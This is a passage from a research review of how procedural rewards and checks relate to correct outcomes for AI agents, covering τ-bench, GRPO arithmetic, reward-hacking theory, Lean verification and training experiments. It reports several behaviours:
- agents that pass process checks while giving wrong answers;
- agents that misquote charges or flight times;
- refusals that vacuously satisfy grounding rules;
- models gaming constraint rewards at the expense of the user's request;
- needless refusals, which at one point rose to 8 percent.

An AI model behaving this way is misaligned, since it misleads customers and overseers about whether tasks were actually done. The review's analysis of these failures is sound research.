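Across the 84 combinations of model and template, compliance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.60. This is fairly strong, but it is a correlation between averages and may not hold for single runs. *RigorBench* (2026) tested coding agents in four harnesses, the software that surrounds a model and directs its work. The harness that enforced planning did better than the other three on both process and outcome, and this gap accounts for most of the overall correlation. Within individual harnesses, the correlation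 between a run's process score and its outcome was 0.12 in one and 0.05 in another, and neither was statistically significant. Agents may well succeed more often in a disciplined harness, but the discipline of a single run is weak evidence of whether it succeeded.

### A guard can raise compliance and lower accuracy

AgentLTL's guard tests each proposed call together with the calls before it. It blocks the call only if the resulting sequence would break a rule no matter what the agent did next. The citation rule above can never block a search, because a citation might still follow, so the software has to check that rule after the run. When the guard blocks a call, the agent gets a warning and can either try something else or override the guard by immediately repeating the identical call.

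Compliance rose for five of the seven models, and accuracy fell for five, though not the same five. DeepSeek-V4-Pro became more compliant, but its accuracy dropped from 94.4 to 71.1 percent. Average accuracy still rose by about two points because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash made very large gains. Elkoussy and Perez write that this kind of blocking helps most models on both measures in their discussion of limitations, but their detailed results contradict that for accuracy.

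In a stricter setting, the guard ended a run after three violations of the same rule, so the agent could no longer recover from its mistakes. Accuracy fell for all seven models, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash dropped from 55.6 to 32.5 percent.

With the milder guard, the models repeated a blocked call in only about 4 percent of the cases that involved arguments and about 1 percent of those that involved the sequence. Repeated calls therefore don't explain the lost accuracy, and Elkoussy and Perez say they can't yet explain when enforcement helps and when it hurts. One plausible cause of the loss is that the guard forced strong models off a route that already worked.

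### Answers that come from the files

In a separate experiment, Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where particular functions and classes were defined in 16 open-source Python projects. The agents could list directories and read files. An answer is correct if it names the right file, and grounded if every file path, function name and identifier in it came from a file the agent had opened. Each model answered 160 questions twice with a default prompt and twice with a strict prompt that allowed only facts from opened files. The four possible combinations, in percent of runs, were:

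| Model | Prompt | Grounded, correct | Grounded, wrong | Ungrounded, correct | Ungrounded, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | default | 3.4 | 48.4 | 7.5 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | strict | 4.1 | 50.6 | 3.8 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | default | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | strict | 0.3 | 3.4 | 59.4 | 36.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | default | 0.0 | 1.6 | 48.8 | 49.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | strict | 3.4 | 9.7 | 44.7 | 42.2 |

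Qwen3.5-9B is the clearest example in these studies of an agent that followed the procedure but got the wrong answer. With the default prompt, about 52 percent of its answers passed the grounding check, and 93 percent of those were wrong. Typically the agent opened the wrong file and named it as the function's location. The path passed the check because the agent had read that file.

The two larger models got about half of the questions right, but almost none of their correct answers were grounded. Elkoussy and Perez infer from this that the models answered from memory. That is possible, but the check also rejects a path that the agent saw in a directory listing without opening the file, so some of these answers may have rested on evidence. The data on popularity don't support the memory explanation either, because the paper reports them inconsistently. In the main text, accuracy falls from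 52 to 24 percent as projects become less popular, as expected if models remember popular code better. The detailed table shows the reverse, with 52 percent for the least popular projects and 24 percent for the most popular, and the discussion in the appendix matches the table.

The strict prompt told agents to reply with a fixed "I don't know" sentence if they couldn't find the answer in the files they had read. Like any refusal, this reply passes the grounding check because it contains no claims to check, but it counts as a wrong answer. Under the strict prompt, about 12 of Qwen3.5-397B's 320 answers passed the check, and 11 of those were refusals. About 30 of Gemma-4-31B's 42 passing answers were refusals. The small Qwen model was the only one whose passing answers were mostly real answers, with refusals making up 16 percent.

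The prompt improved Qwen3.5-397B, but the improvement hardly showed in the grounding check. The model read seven more files per run on average, and its share of correct answers rose by ten percentage points. Nearly all of those correct answers still failed the check. A single unsupported name is enough to make a long answer fail.

Elkoussy and Perez also gave the traces to an LLM judge and asked whether the evidence supported every claim. The judge and the grounding check agreed on 77.6 percent of traces, which sounds respectable. But the check passed only 20.9 percent of answers and the judge only 6.4 percent. Two graders who handed out verdicts at random in those proportions would agree about 75.4 percent of the time, mostly because both would fail nearly everything. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds that chance level, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

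kappa = (0.776 − 0.754) ÷ (1 − 0.754) ≈ 0.09

Elkoussy and Perez's figures imply that only about 2.5 percent of traces passed both the grounding check and the judge, so the check rejected more than half of the answers that the judge accepted. This does not support their conclusion that the judge treats grounding, as their check defines it, as necessary but not sufficient, and the two graders were apparently measuring different things.

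### Corrupt success in customer service

Cao and colleagues started from runs that a benchmark had already passed. They took the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, ran each task four times with three models, and had an LLM judge compare what each agent read, said and did. Four of the comparisons are consistency tests:

- Data faithfulness compares the agent's statements with the tool results. An agent that reads a fare of $200 and quotes $150 fails.
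- Policy faithfulness compares what the agent tells the customer about the rules with the written policy. One agent told a Gold member that each passenger could check one bag free, when the policy allowed at least three.
- Policy compliance compares the agent's actions with the policy, for example whether it changed a destination that the airline doesn't allow customers to change.
- Execution consistency compares the actions the agent claims or promises with the calls it makes.

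Two further tests cover whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered her questions. A benchmark success that fails any of the six is a corrupt success. The corrupt shares below follow from the success rates before and after the tests:

| Model | Domain | Success | Success with all six tests passed | Corrupt share of successes | All four trials succeed | All four also pass the tests |
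|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

Mistral scores higher than Kimi on retail tasks under the benchmark's own scoring, but lower once the tests apply. The figures in the last two columns drop so much because one violation in any of the four trials makes the whole set count as a failure.

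Every run counted in the range of 27 to 78 percent failed a test of procedure, so the range doesn't measure how often compliant agents get things wrong.

Some results were still wrong in ways the database comparison couldn't detect. In one Mistral run, the agent quoted a customer $69 for an upgrade, got his consent and charged his gift card $209. The final database matched the benchmark's expected state. In a Kimi run, the agent booked the right flight but told the customer it left at 5 p.m., when the tool result listed 11 p.m. In another Mistral run, the customer agreed to a business-class upgrade for three people, but the conversation ended before the agent had changed anything. The run passed because the correct response was to leave the booking alone.

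Cao and colleagues don't count how many runs were compliant but wrong, but their averages imply a minimum for GPT-5. On the airline tasks, its failure rates on the six tests of procedure add up to 43 percent, so at least 57 percent of runs passed all six, even if no run failed more than one. Only 44 percent passed all six and the benchmark as well, so at least roughly 13 percent passed every test of procedure but failed the task, as scored by the benchmark. The other two models fail too many tests for this calculation to give a useful minimum.

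GPT-5 was also the judge, which makes its lead less certain. If GPT-5 misreads a policy when it serves a customer, it may misread the same policy when it grades the transcript and miss the violation. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that the judge had marked as corrupt and confirmed 124 of them, with similar rates for all three models, which is good evidence that the judge raised few false alarms. They don't report a comparable review of the runs that the judge cleared, so we don't know how many violations it missed, or whether it missed more of its own. Such a bias would have to be enormous to explain the gap between GPT-5 and Mistral, but a smaller one could explain the airline gap between GPT-5 and Kimi, 27 versus 38 percent.

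The manual review also found faults in τ-bench. In one task, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that the airline didn't allow her to cancel or change. GPT-5 correctly refused and offered her a new booking for $186, which the policy permits. The language model playing the customer accepted but put its end-of-conversation marker in the same message, so GPT-5 never got a turn to make the booking. The run earned full marks because the database was unchanged.

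The agent would have failed the task if it had made the booking, because the database comparison penalises any change. The task's written criteria cover only the old reservation, which the new booking would not have changed. The person who wrote the task evidently hadn't considered that an agent might refuse the request and then sell the customer something else. A second run, with a bereaved customer and a $771 booking, ended the same way. These accidental successes are few, but they inflate the benchmark's success rate, and some also count as corrupt successes through no fault of the agent.

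### A checklist for research agents

Unlike customer service, most research tasks have no written policies to test against. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026), a position paper published at the EACL computational linguistics conference, proposes that experts write a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each task. An LLM judge reads the full trace and answers the questions, and the compliance score is the share of yes answers. A weighted version counts important steps more.

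The evaluation covered 15 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, and 5 new ones. One new task is to find how many points Formula 1 drivers over 28 scored in a particular 2012 race. Its checklist has 12 questions, including whether the agent searched for the race calendar, identified the right five drivers, and used code to add up their points.

GPT-4.1 found the right answer, 46, but added the points without running code and scored 84. GPT-4.1-mini used the tools as required but got the drivers wrong, gave a wrong total and scored 97. It scored higher because Gritta and colleagues penalise missing tool use more heavily than faulty reasoning about what the tools returned. Without weights, GPT-4.1 would have scored 92. GPT-4.1-mini would have too if the drivers were its only miss, as its score of 97 suggests. The checklist detected the error that made the total wrong, but because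 of the weighting it lowered the score only slightly.

On the five new tasks, the two models had almost the same weighted compliance (79.8 and 79.6), but GPT-4.1 solved four tasks and GPT-4.1-mini solved three. On the 15 GAIA tasks, o3-mini had by far the lowest compliance, at 44.3, yet it solved six tasks, while GPT-4.1-mini solved five with a compliance of 70.2. With so few tasks, one different answer would change the order. Gritta and colleagues present the study as a test of feasibility and recommend that developers read the runs in which compliance and accuracy diverge. The cause may be a shortcut or reasoning error by the agent, a mistake in the checklist, or a valid route that the checklist's author didn't think of.

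## What theory says about rewarding procedure

A developer who wants both good form and right answers can add two scores, using a weight λ (lambda) between 0 and 1:

R = λ × format + (1 − λ) × answer

Suppose a check gives a response λ points for being well-formed and 1 − λ points for having the right answer. A well-formed wrong answer then scores λ and a malformed right answer scores 1 − λ, so the wrong answer scores higher whenever λ is above one half. For example, if the correct refund is $72 and λ is 0.6, a well-formed response that gives $80 scores 0.6, while a response that gives $72 with a formatting fault scores 0.4.

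A smaller λ reverses that order. For any λ between 0 and 1, only a response that is correct in both format and answer earns the full reward of 1, so a model that could always produce such a response would maximize its reward only by doing so. A high average reward also guarantees some accuracy, because format contributes at most λ. An agent with an average reward of R is right in at least (R − λ) ÷ (1 − λ) of its runs. An average of 0.96 therefore guarantees a correct answer in at least 95 percent of runs at λ = 0.2, but only 60 percent at λ = 0.9.

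This guarantee is worth little early in training, when the model gets most answers wrong.

### Eight wrong answers

GRPO, the algorithm behind most of the tool-use rewards described earlier, turns each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. *ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026) uses this formula with groups of eight responses to train an assistant for investment advisers.

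Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a refund. All eight have the wrong amount, and four are well-formed. Four rewards are λ and four are 0, so the mean is λ/2. Every reward lies exactly λ/2 from the mean, which makes the standard deviation λ/2 as well. The well-formed attempts get an advantage of +1 and the malformed ones get −1, for any positive λ. The whole update concerns format, and cutting the weight from 0.5 to 0.01 changes nothing. (Liu's version adds a small constant to the denominator, but that matters only if λ is about as small.)

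The weight starts to matter as soon as one attempt is right. In the second group below, one attempt has the right amount but bad format, four are well-formed and wrong, and three are malformed and wrong:

| Group | Attempt | Advantage at λ = 0.6 | Advantage at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | Well-formed, wrong | +1 | +1 |
| All wrong | Malformed, wrong | −1 | −1 |
| One right | Malformed, right | +0.18 | +2.45 |
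| One right | Well-formed, wrong | +0.90 | 0 |
| One right | Malformed, wrong | −1.26 | −0.82 |

Learning the format first isn't necessarily bad, since the software can't execute a call it can't parse. But GRPO gives every word of a response the same advantage, so if $80 happens to appear more often in the well-formed attempts than in the malformed ones, the update also reinforces $80.

A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. The advantages in the all-wrong group are then +λ/2 and −λ/2, so a small weight does produce a small push. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, explains that the division also exaggerates the advantages in groups whose rewards are nearly unanimous. If only one of the eight wrong attempts were well-formed, its advantage under ordinary GRPO would be about +2.65. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*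 (2025), dropping the division improved results when the reward was a noisy learned score, but made little difference when the reward was sparse and free of noise.

*GDPO* (2026) normalises the rewards separately before adding them, and reports better results than GRPO on both format and correctness in tool calling. In the group where every answer is wrong, the format scores would still be +1 and −1 unless the developer applies the weights after normalising.

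The pressure stops once the model has learned the format. If all eight attempts are well-formed, each reward contains the same λ, and subtracting the mean removes it. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) warns that a format reward can saturate early, dominate the total and dilute the accuracy reward. Under the formula, this can happen within a group only while some of its attempts miss the format.

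### What a strict gate costs

A strict gate like Tool-N1's gives every attempt in the all-wrong group a reward of 0, so every advantage is 0. This removes the pressure towards well-formed wrong answers, but it also leaves no signal to learn from. The advantages are also 0 when all eight attempts are right, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out.

These empty groups are common when a model is weak. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of earning the reward, about 92 percent of groups of eight contain no success. If the chance is 10 percent, about 43 percent of groups contain none. The gate also wastes the second group in the table, because its one right answer is malformed and earns 0 like the rest.

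When every attempt in a group is wrong, an additive reward can still teach format, which may be why ToolRL's smallest model did worse when it was rewarded only for a complete match. A smoother gate, which scales the reward for procedure by how close the answer is to correct, gives some signal as long as the attempts differ in how wrong they are.

### A penalty of ten

Liu's assistant has to obey financial rules, such as never guaranteeing a yield or recommending an individual stock. The reward for a run is the sum of four parts:

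- Format is 1 or 0.
- Correctness runs from 0 to 1. It multiplies three factors: whether all tool names are real, what share of the required tools the agent called, and how accurate the arguments were.
- Efficiency runs from 0 to 1 and falls with every step beyond the shortest known solution.
- Compliance is 0, or −10 if the run breaks a rule.

The correctness score works as a gate because it multiplies three factors, so a 0 on any one of them makes the whole score 0. When Liu added the factors instead, the rate of tool-call errors rose from 15 to 22 percent and the share of completed tasks fell from 88 to 80 percent. The published formula only adds the format score, so a malformed run that is otherwise perfect still gets 2 points out of 3, although Liu calls this score a gate too.

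An otherwise perfect run that breaks a rule scores 3 − 10 = −7. No compliant run can score below 0, so even one that achieves nothing ranks higher. If the efficiency score is capped at its stated maximum, a refusal that calls no tools and passes the format check gets 1 point for format, 1 for being short and 0 for correctness, for a total of 2. An otherwise perfect attempt scores 3 if it follows the rules and −7 if it breaks one, so on average it beats the refusal only if the chance of a violation is below 10 percent.

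This ranking makes sense when a violation does serious harm and inaction does little. An adviser who gets no answer about a client's holdings can look them up herself, but a firm can't easily take back a promise of a guaranteed yield once a client has relied on it. The ranking is wrong when inaction is itself dangerous, as in clinical triage, or when the rule is a formality. It also depends on the checker being accurate, because a false alarm takes ten points from a good run.

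Liu's checker uses text patterns and a small classifier, and it misses some violations. When an adviser asked whether a client had made large withdrawals, one version of the assistant gave the amount, then added that the client might be losing confidence in the market and recommended monitoring her emotional state. The reply passed the checker, although Liu considers it non-compliant. To address such cases, Liu trained the model further on pairs of replies ranked by compliance officers. At first, this training raised the rate of needless refusals to 8 percent. Liu cut the rate to 1.5 percent, partly by adding about 300 pairs in which the helpful reply was preferable to the overcautious one.

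Any penalty above 3 ranks a run that breaks a rule below every compliant run, even if it is otherwise perfect. Liu reports, without giving figures, that a penalty of 5 was still too small and that 20 brought no further gain. GRPO's formula may explain why 20 didn't help. Suppose a group has four perfect runs, worth 3 points each, and four well-formed runs of ideal length that used the wrong tool, worth 2 each. The perfect runs have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. If one of the perfect runs breaks a rule, a penalty of 10 lowers its reward to −7 and its advantage to −2.62. A penalty of 20 would lower the advantage only to −2.64.

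The violation also changes the advantages of the other runs. The three remaining perfect runs now get +0.56, and the four wrong ones get +0.24. Training therefore reinforces the wrong runs, because their rewards are above the group's average.

### Paying for the part you can measure

Economists have studied a similar problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, ask how an employer should pay a worker who has several duties when the employer can measure only some of them. In their model, the worker divides effort among the duties, the employer sees a noisy measure of the results, and pay is a fixed sum plus a rate times that measure.

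One of their examples is a contractor who remodels a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but can't measure care or courtesy, and the job is worthless without them. The model assumes that the burden on the contractor depends only on total effort, so time spent on speed makes care more burdensome. It also assumes that the contractor is content to work a certain number of hours without a bonus.

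If the homeowner pays a bonus for speed, the contractor puts all the effort into speed and none into care, which makes the job worthless. With a fixed wage, the contractor works the hours that cause no hardship and is willing to divide them between speed and care as the homeowner asks. The homeowner therefore does best to pay no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk.

The result can reverse if the two duties help each other. Suppose the worker does some of each duty, and only the first is measurable. The best bonus on it then has the same sign as

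B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured duties, respectively. C₂₂ is how fast the marginal cost of the unmeasured duty rises with more of that duty, and C₁₂ is how fast it rises with more of the measured one. Let B₁ = 1, B₂ = 2 and C₂₂ = 1. If the duties compete, with C₁₂ = 0.6, the expression B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ equals −0.2, and the employer should discourage the measured duty. If each duty makes the other easier, with C₁₂ = −0.6, the expression equals 2.2, and a bonus for the measured duty is worth more than its effect on that duty alone.

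A language model earns no wage and has no known dislike of work, so the theory applies only if something else is scarce, such as response length or training steps. If so, it matters whether a rewarded step helps the agent get the answer right or uses up resources it needs to do so. At the refund desk, the eligibility check helps because it returns the $72. Requiring a long justification for every call might hurt if it uses up space the agent needs for the task.

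Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that employers can restrict competing activities instead of paying more for the duty they want. In roughly the same way, a guard that blocks payment until the eligibility check has run enforces the check without adding to the reward.

### When a proxy can be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) study the more general question of whether raising a proxy reward, such as a procedural score, can ever lower the true reward. They call two reward functions hackable if some policy (a rule, possibly randomized, by which an agent chooses its actions) scores higher than another policy on one function but lower on the other.

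In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each room equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot simply picks which rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms.

Similarly, the additive reward can be unhackable when an agent must choose among fixed behaviours, but not when it can randomise between them. Let the true reward be 1 for the correct refund and 0 otherwise, and suppose an agent must choose one of four behaviours: right or wrong, each with good or bad format. If λ is below one half, a wrong behaviour never scores higher than a right one, so the additive reward is unhackable. But suppose agents can randomise, and λ is 0.2. An agent that always pays the wrong amount, $80, in perfect format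 gets an average reward of 0.2. Another that always gets the format wrong but pays the right amount 20 percent of the time averages 0.16. The first agent scores higher even though it is never right. Such a pair exists for every λ above 0.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the agent can vary its probabilities freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Average reward is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each situation, so if two non-constant rewards rank policies differently, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. This is true even among policies that already score close to the maximum. For a finite list of policies, however, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking.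 Language models usually sample their output, so the first result is more relevant to them.

The proofs assume a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. A rule about the order of calls fits these assumptions if the situation includes the record of earlier calls. The definition is very strict, as the paper acknowledges, because it counts any pair of policies, including pairs that training would never reach. A hackable reward therefore may not lead to hacking in practice.

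*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a definition closer to what developers worry about. The proxy must first correlate with the true reward under some ordinary reference policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict. An additive reward avoids hacking under this definition if the answer score is accurate and the model can reach the top score, because only right answers earn that score. A purely procedural reward can fail, since an agent that follows every step but always pays $80 also gets the top score.

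### Where following the rules guarantees the truth

In formal proof, following the procedure guarantees a true result. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs so that a computer can check them. Each permitted step preserves truth, so permitted steps from true axioms can't lead to a falsehood. A reward for passing this check can't favour a wrong proof unless the checker has a bug. But the guarantee covers only the statement as written in Lean.

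On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long, too many for anyone to read in a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after checking the steps and the statement separately.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reported that Lean checked the proof's steps by computer, compiling all 175,187 modules without errors, and that the main theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms. An additional axiom could have let the proof assume its conclusion. Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming that set theory is sound.

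Humans had to read the statement, and experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof, so nobody had tailored it to what Alpöge could prove. Volunteers then put the library's statement in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

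A wrong statement can look entirely normal. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any attempted proof, so this error would soon be noticed. An error that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean then accepts the proof.

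The code can also prove something true that isn't the paper's main claim. In October 2026, OpenAI published Lean code with 290 theorems. According to the Xena post, in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. In one case, the paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the code's headline theorem is one of the paper's corollaries.

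### What Lean can prove about an agent

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to check agents on three levels. It starts from a workflow, a written plan that divides a task into steps and names the information each step reads and writes.

The first level checks the plan's structure, for example whether a step reads a value that no earlier step produces. At the refund desk, this check could prove that the payment step has an amount to read.

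The second level gives each step conditions that must hold before it and conditions that should hold after it. Lean proves that the earlier steps supply everything each step needs, assuming the language model can carry out any step whose starting conditions hold. If the payment step should end with "the refund equals the authorised amount", this level assumes that the model can achieve that, so it can't prove that the model will enter $72.

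The third level checks whether the conditions held in an actual run. Lean checks the conditions it can decide, ordinary programs check others, and an LLM judge assesses those that exist only in plain language. This level would catch the $80 if someone had written the condition on the amount. But its findings apply only to that run, and any that rely on the judge are only as reliable as the judge.

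Wang and colleagues compared three workflows that passed the second level with three that failed it. On 50 difficult programming tasks, five models solved an average of 58.3 percent with the passing workflows and 43.5 percent with the failing ones. On 100 questions about AI papers, the figures were 36.6 and 27.5 percent. A consistent plan seems to help, although six workflows are a small sample and the passing ones may have been better in ways the check doesn't cover. Even with a verified plan, the models failed about 42 percent of the programming tasks.

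A language model usually writes the conditions from the plain-language instructions. These conditions serve as the theorem's statement, but experts haven't spent years scrutinising them as they have the Riemann hypothesis. If the model writes "a refund was paid" where the policy requires "the authorised refund was paid", the overpaying run still satisfies the plan, even if Lean verifies the plan without error.

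### Rules that nothing can break

A correct proof can also establish something empty. "Every even prime above 2 is a perfect square" is true, because there are no even primes above 2. The same logic is behind the vacuous passes described earlier. The grounding rule that every refusal satisfies might read:

`∀c: Claim(c) → Supported(c)`

The tool results must support every claim in the answer. In logic, this condition is false only if the answer contains a claim that the tool results don't support. A refusal contains no claims, so it meets the condition.

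When a developer uses this rule as a reward, an agent can earn the reward most reliably by refusing to answer. Suppose each claim an agent makes has a 90 percent chance of being supported, independently of the others. An answer with five claims passes about 59 percent of the time, an answer with one claim passes 90 percent of the time, and a refusal always passes. The agent can raise its score by checking its claims more carefully, but also by making fewer of them.

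Requiring at least one supported claim closes this loophole:

`(∃c: Claim(c)) ∧ (∀c: Claim(c) → Supported(c))`

The stricter rule would fail an agent that rightly refused a refund without giving details, and pass one that refused a valid request but correctly quoted the order number. Distinguishing a justified refusal from an evasive one requires checking whether the customer was entitled to the refund.

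## Training experiments with procedural rewards

Researchers can find out what a model learns from a procedural reward by training it with that reward alone. Two groups did this in 2025 with mathematics problems. Both used GRPO and compared a reward for correct answers with a reward for only the form of the solution.

### Rewarding only the form

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward of 1 for any response that put something, right or wrong, in the box meant for the final answer. After 300 training steps, its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, had risen 13.8 percentage points from a starting score of 49.4 percent. With a reward for correct answers, it rose 29.1 points.

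Rewarding the model for putting its answers in boxes improved its accuracy in mathematics, but two other rewards improved it more. Random rewards raised accuracy by 21.4 points, and rewarding only certain wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points. Most of the gain from the format reward therefore probably had little to do with boxes.

Shao and colleagues trace much of the improvement to the model's habit of writing Python code in its responses, although nothing ran the code. Before training, it wrote code in 65 percent of its responses, and was right in 61 percent of those and 28 percent of the rest. It had tackled 175 of the 500 problems without code, and after 150 steps of format training it used code on 152 of them. Its accuracy on those 152 rose from 23.7 to 78.3 percent, which accounts for about three quarters of the overall improvement at that point.

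To test whether the code mattered, Shao and colleagues withheld the format reward from any response that contained the word "python". The format reward then stopped improving the model.

Llama and OLMo models generally gained little from such rewards or got worse. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98 percent of its responses but was right only about half as often with code as without it. The plain format reward lowered its accuracy, but a reward that also excluded code raised it by 8.9 points. The effect of rewarding form therefore depended on the model's existing tendencies, which the developer had not chosen.

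Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, used a stricter check, in which a mathematics program had to be able to parse the answer. They tested six models on three sets of problems. These are the average scores in percent, with the share of the normal training gain that the format reward achieved:

| Model | Untrained | Answers rewarded | Format rewarded | Share of gain |
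|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 101% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (OctoThinker) | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 59% |
| Mistral-7B (Mathstral) | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 44% |

One of the three sets has only 30 problems, so one problem in it changes the three-set average by 1.1 points. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but the gap between the Qwen models and the Llama and Mistral models is larger.

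For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the two rewards worked equally well for the first 15 steps, which accounted for about 85 percent of the total improvement. From then on, the format-only run barely improved, even after 100 steps. GRPO's formula predicts such a plateau once the model has learned the format.

Xin and colleagues also measured form and correctness separately on MATH-500. Format training raised the share of well-formed responses from 87.3 to 96.3 percent and the share of right answers from 61.7 to 70.1 percent. Subtracting the share of right answers from the share of well-formed responses shows that at least 25.6 percent of responses were well-formed but wrong before training, and at least 26.2 percent were afterwards. The model was right more often because fewer responses were malformed, while the share that was well-formed but wrong probably stayed about the same. Training that rewarded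 correct answers but not form produced almost as many well-formed responses (95.0 percent) and more right answers (74.0 percent).

Xin and colleagues attribute the improvement to knowledge the model already had. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved 94 percent of the MATH-500 problems at least once, and the format-trained model solved the same number. Training made a right answer more likely on the first attempt. They acknowledge that this kind of reward can therefore help only if the model already has the ability.

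### Gains that may be memory

Follow-up studies have questioned whether even the Qwen gains are real, because Qwen models may have seen the test problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the training with random rewards, rewards for any wrong answer, and rewards for matching the model's most common wrong answer. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, only rewards for correct answers produced lasting gains, according to the literature review in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026).

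*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) extended the result to a newer model, Qwen3-8B, which improved greatly when training rewarded incorrect answers. Llama and OLMo models' scores stayed low, as they had in Shao and colleagues' experiments. The paper attributes the Qwen gains to memorised answers that training brings out. The results for random rewards have replicated less consistently. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes conflicting experiments, including one in which random rewards didn't reliably help and sometimes did harm.

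These follow-ups used random or incorrect rewards, so they don't show what a format reward does. Xin and colleagues tested their format-trained Qwen model on three further problem sets that they consider uncontaminated. Its average rose from 5.2 to 14.6 percent, compared with 16.3 percent for the model trained on correct answers. Memorisation is unlikely to explain that gain. Some of it may come from giving answers in a form the grader could read.

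Shao and colleagues revised their paper in February 2026 and now emphasise a bias in GRPO itself. The algorithm clips each update, which limits how far one step can change the probability of a word. They show that this limit can strengthen the model's existing habits, even when the reward carries no information. They also warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvement in capability.

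### Meeting the constraint and neglecting the request

Open-ended writing tasks, unlike mathematics problems, usually have no single right answer to check, and a model can satisfy the checkable part of an instruction while ignoring the rest. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word more than once. A useful recipe will probably repeat some words, so a model that obeys the rule may produce text that is useless for making tiramisu. They found that models trained with rewards for such constraints tend to prioritize the constraint over the task, whereas many other models do the reverse.

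Their training rewarded an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model for each constraint that a short program could confirm. These are its scores before and after:

| Test | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | constraints of the kinds used in training | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | new kinds of constraint | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | quality of replies, according to an LLM judge | 33.5 | 21.3 |
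| GSM8K | school mathematics | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU | general knowledge | 68.7 | 66.4 |

The rise on IFBench counts in favour of the reward, because the model had never trained on those constraints. On the constraints about word choice, its score rose from 7.0 to 48.1. But Pyatkin and colleagues describe the harm to the model's AlpacaEval score as slight, when the score fell by more than a third. They suggest adding a second reward based on human preferences.

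In October 2026, Yoon, Seo and colleagues repeated this kind of training in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, using the constraint data released with IFBench. Across five model settings, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the average share of satisfied constraints rose from 27.0 to 44.9 percent. An LLM judge's average rating of how well the replies answered the request fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10, with a decline in every setting.

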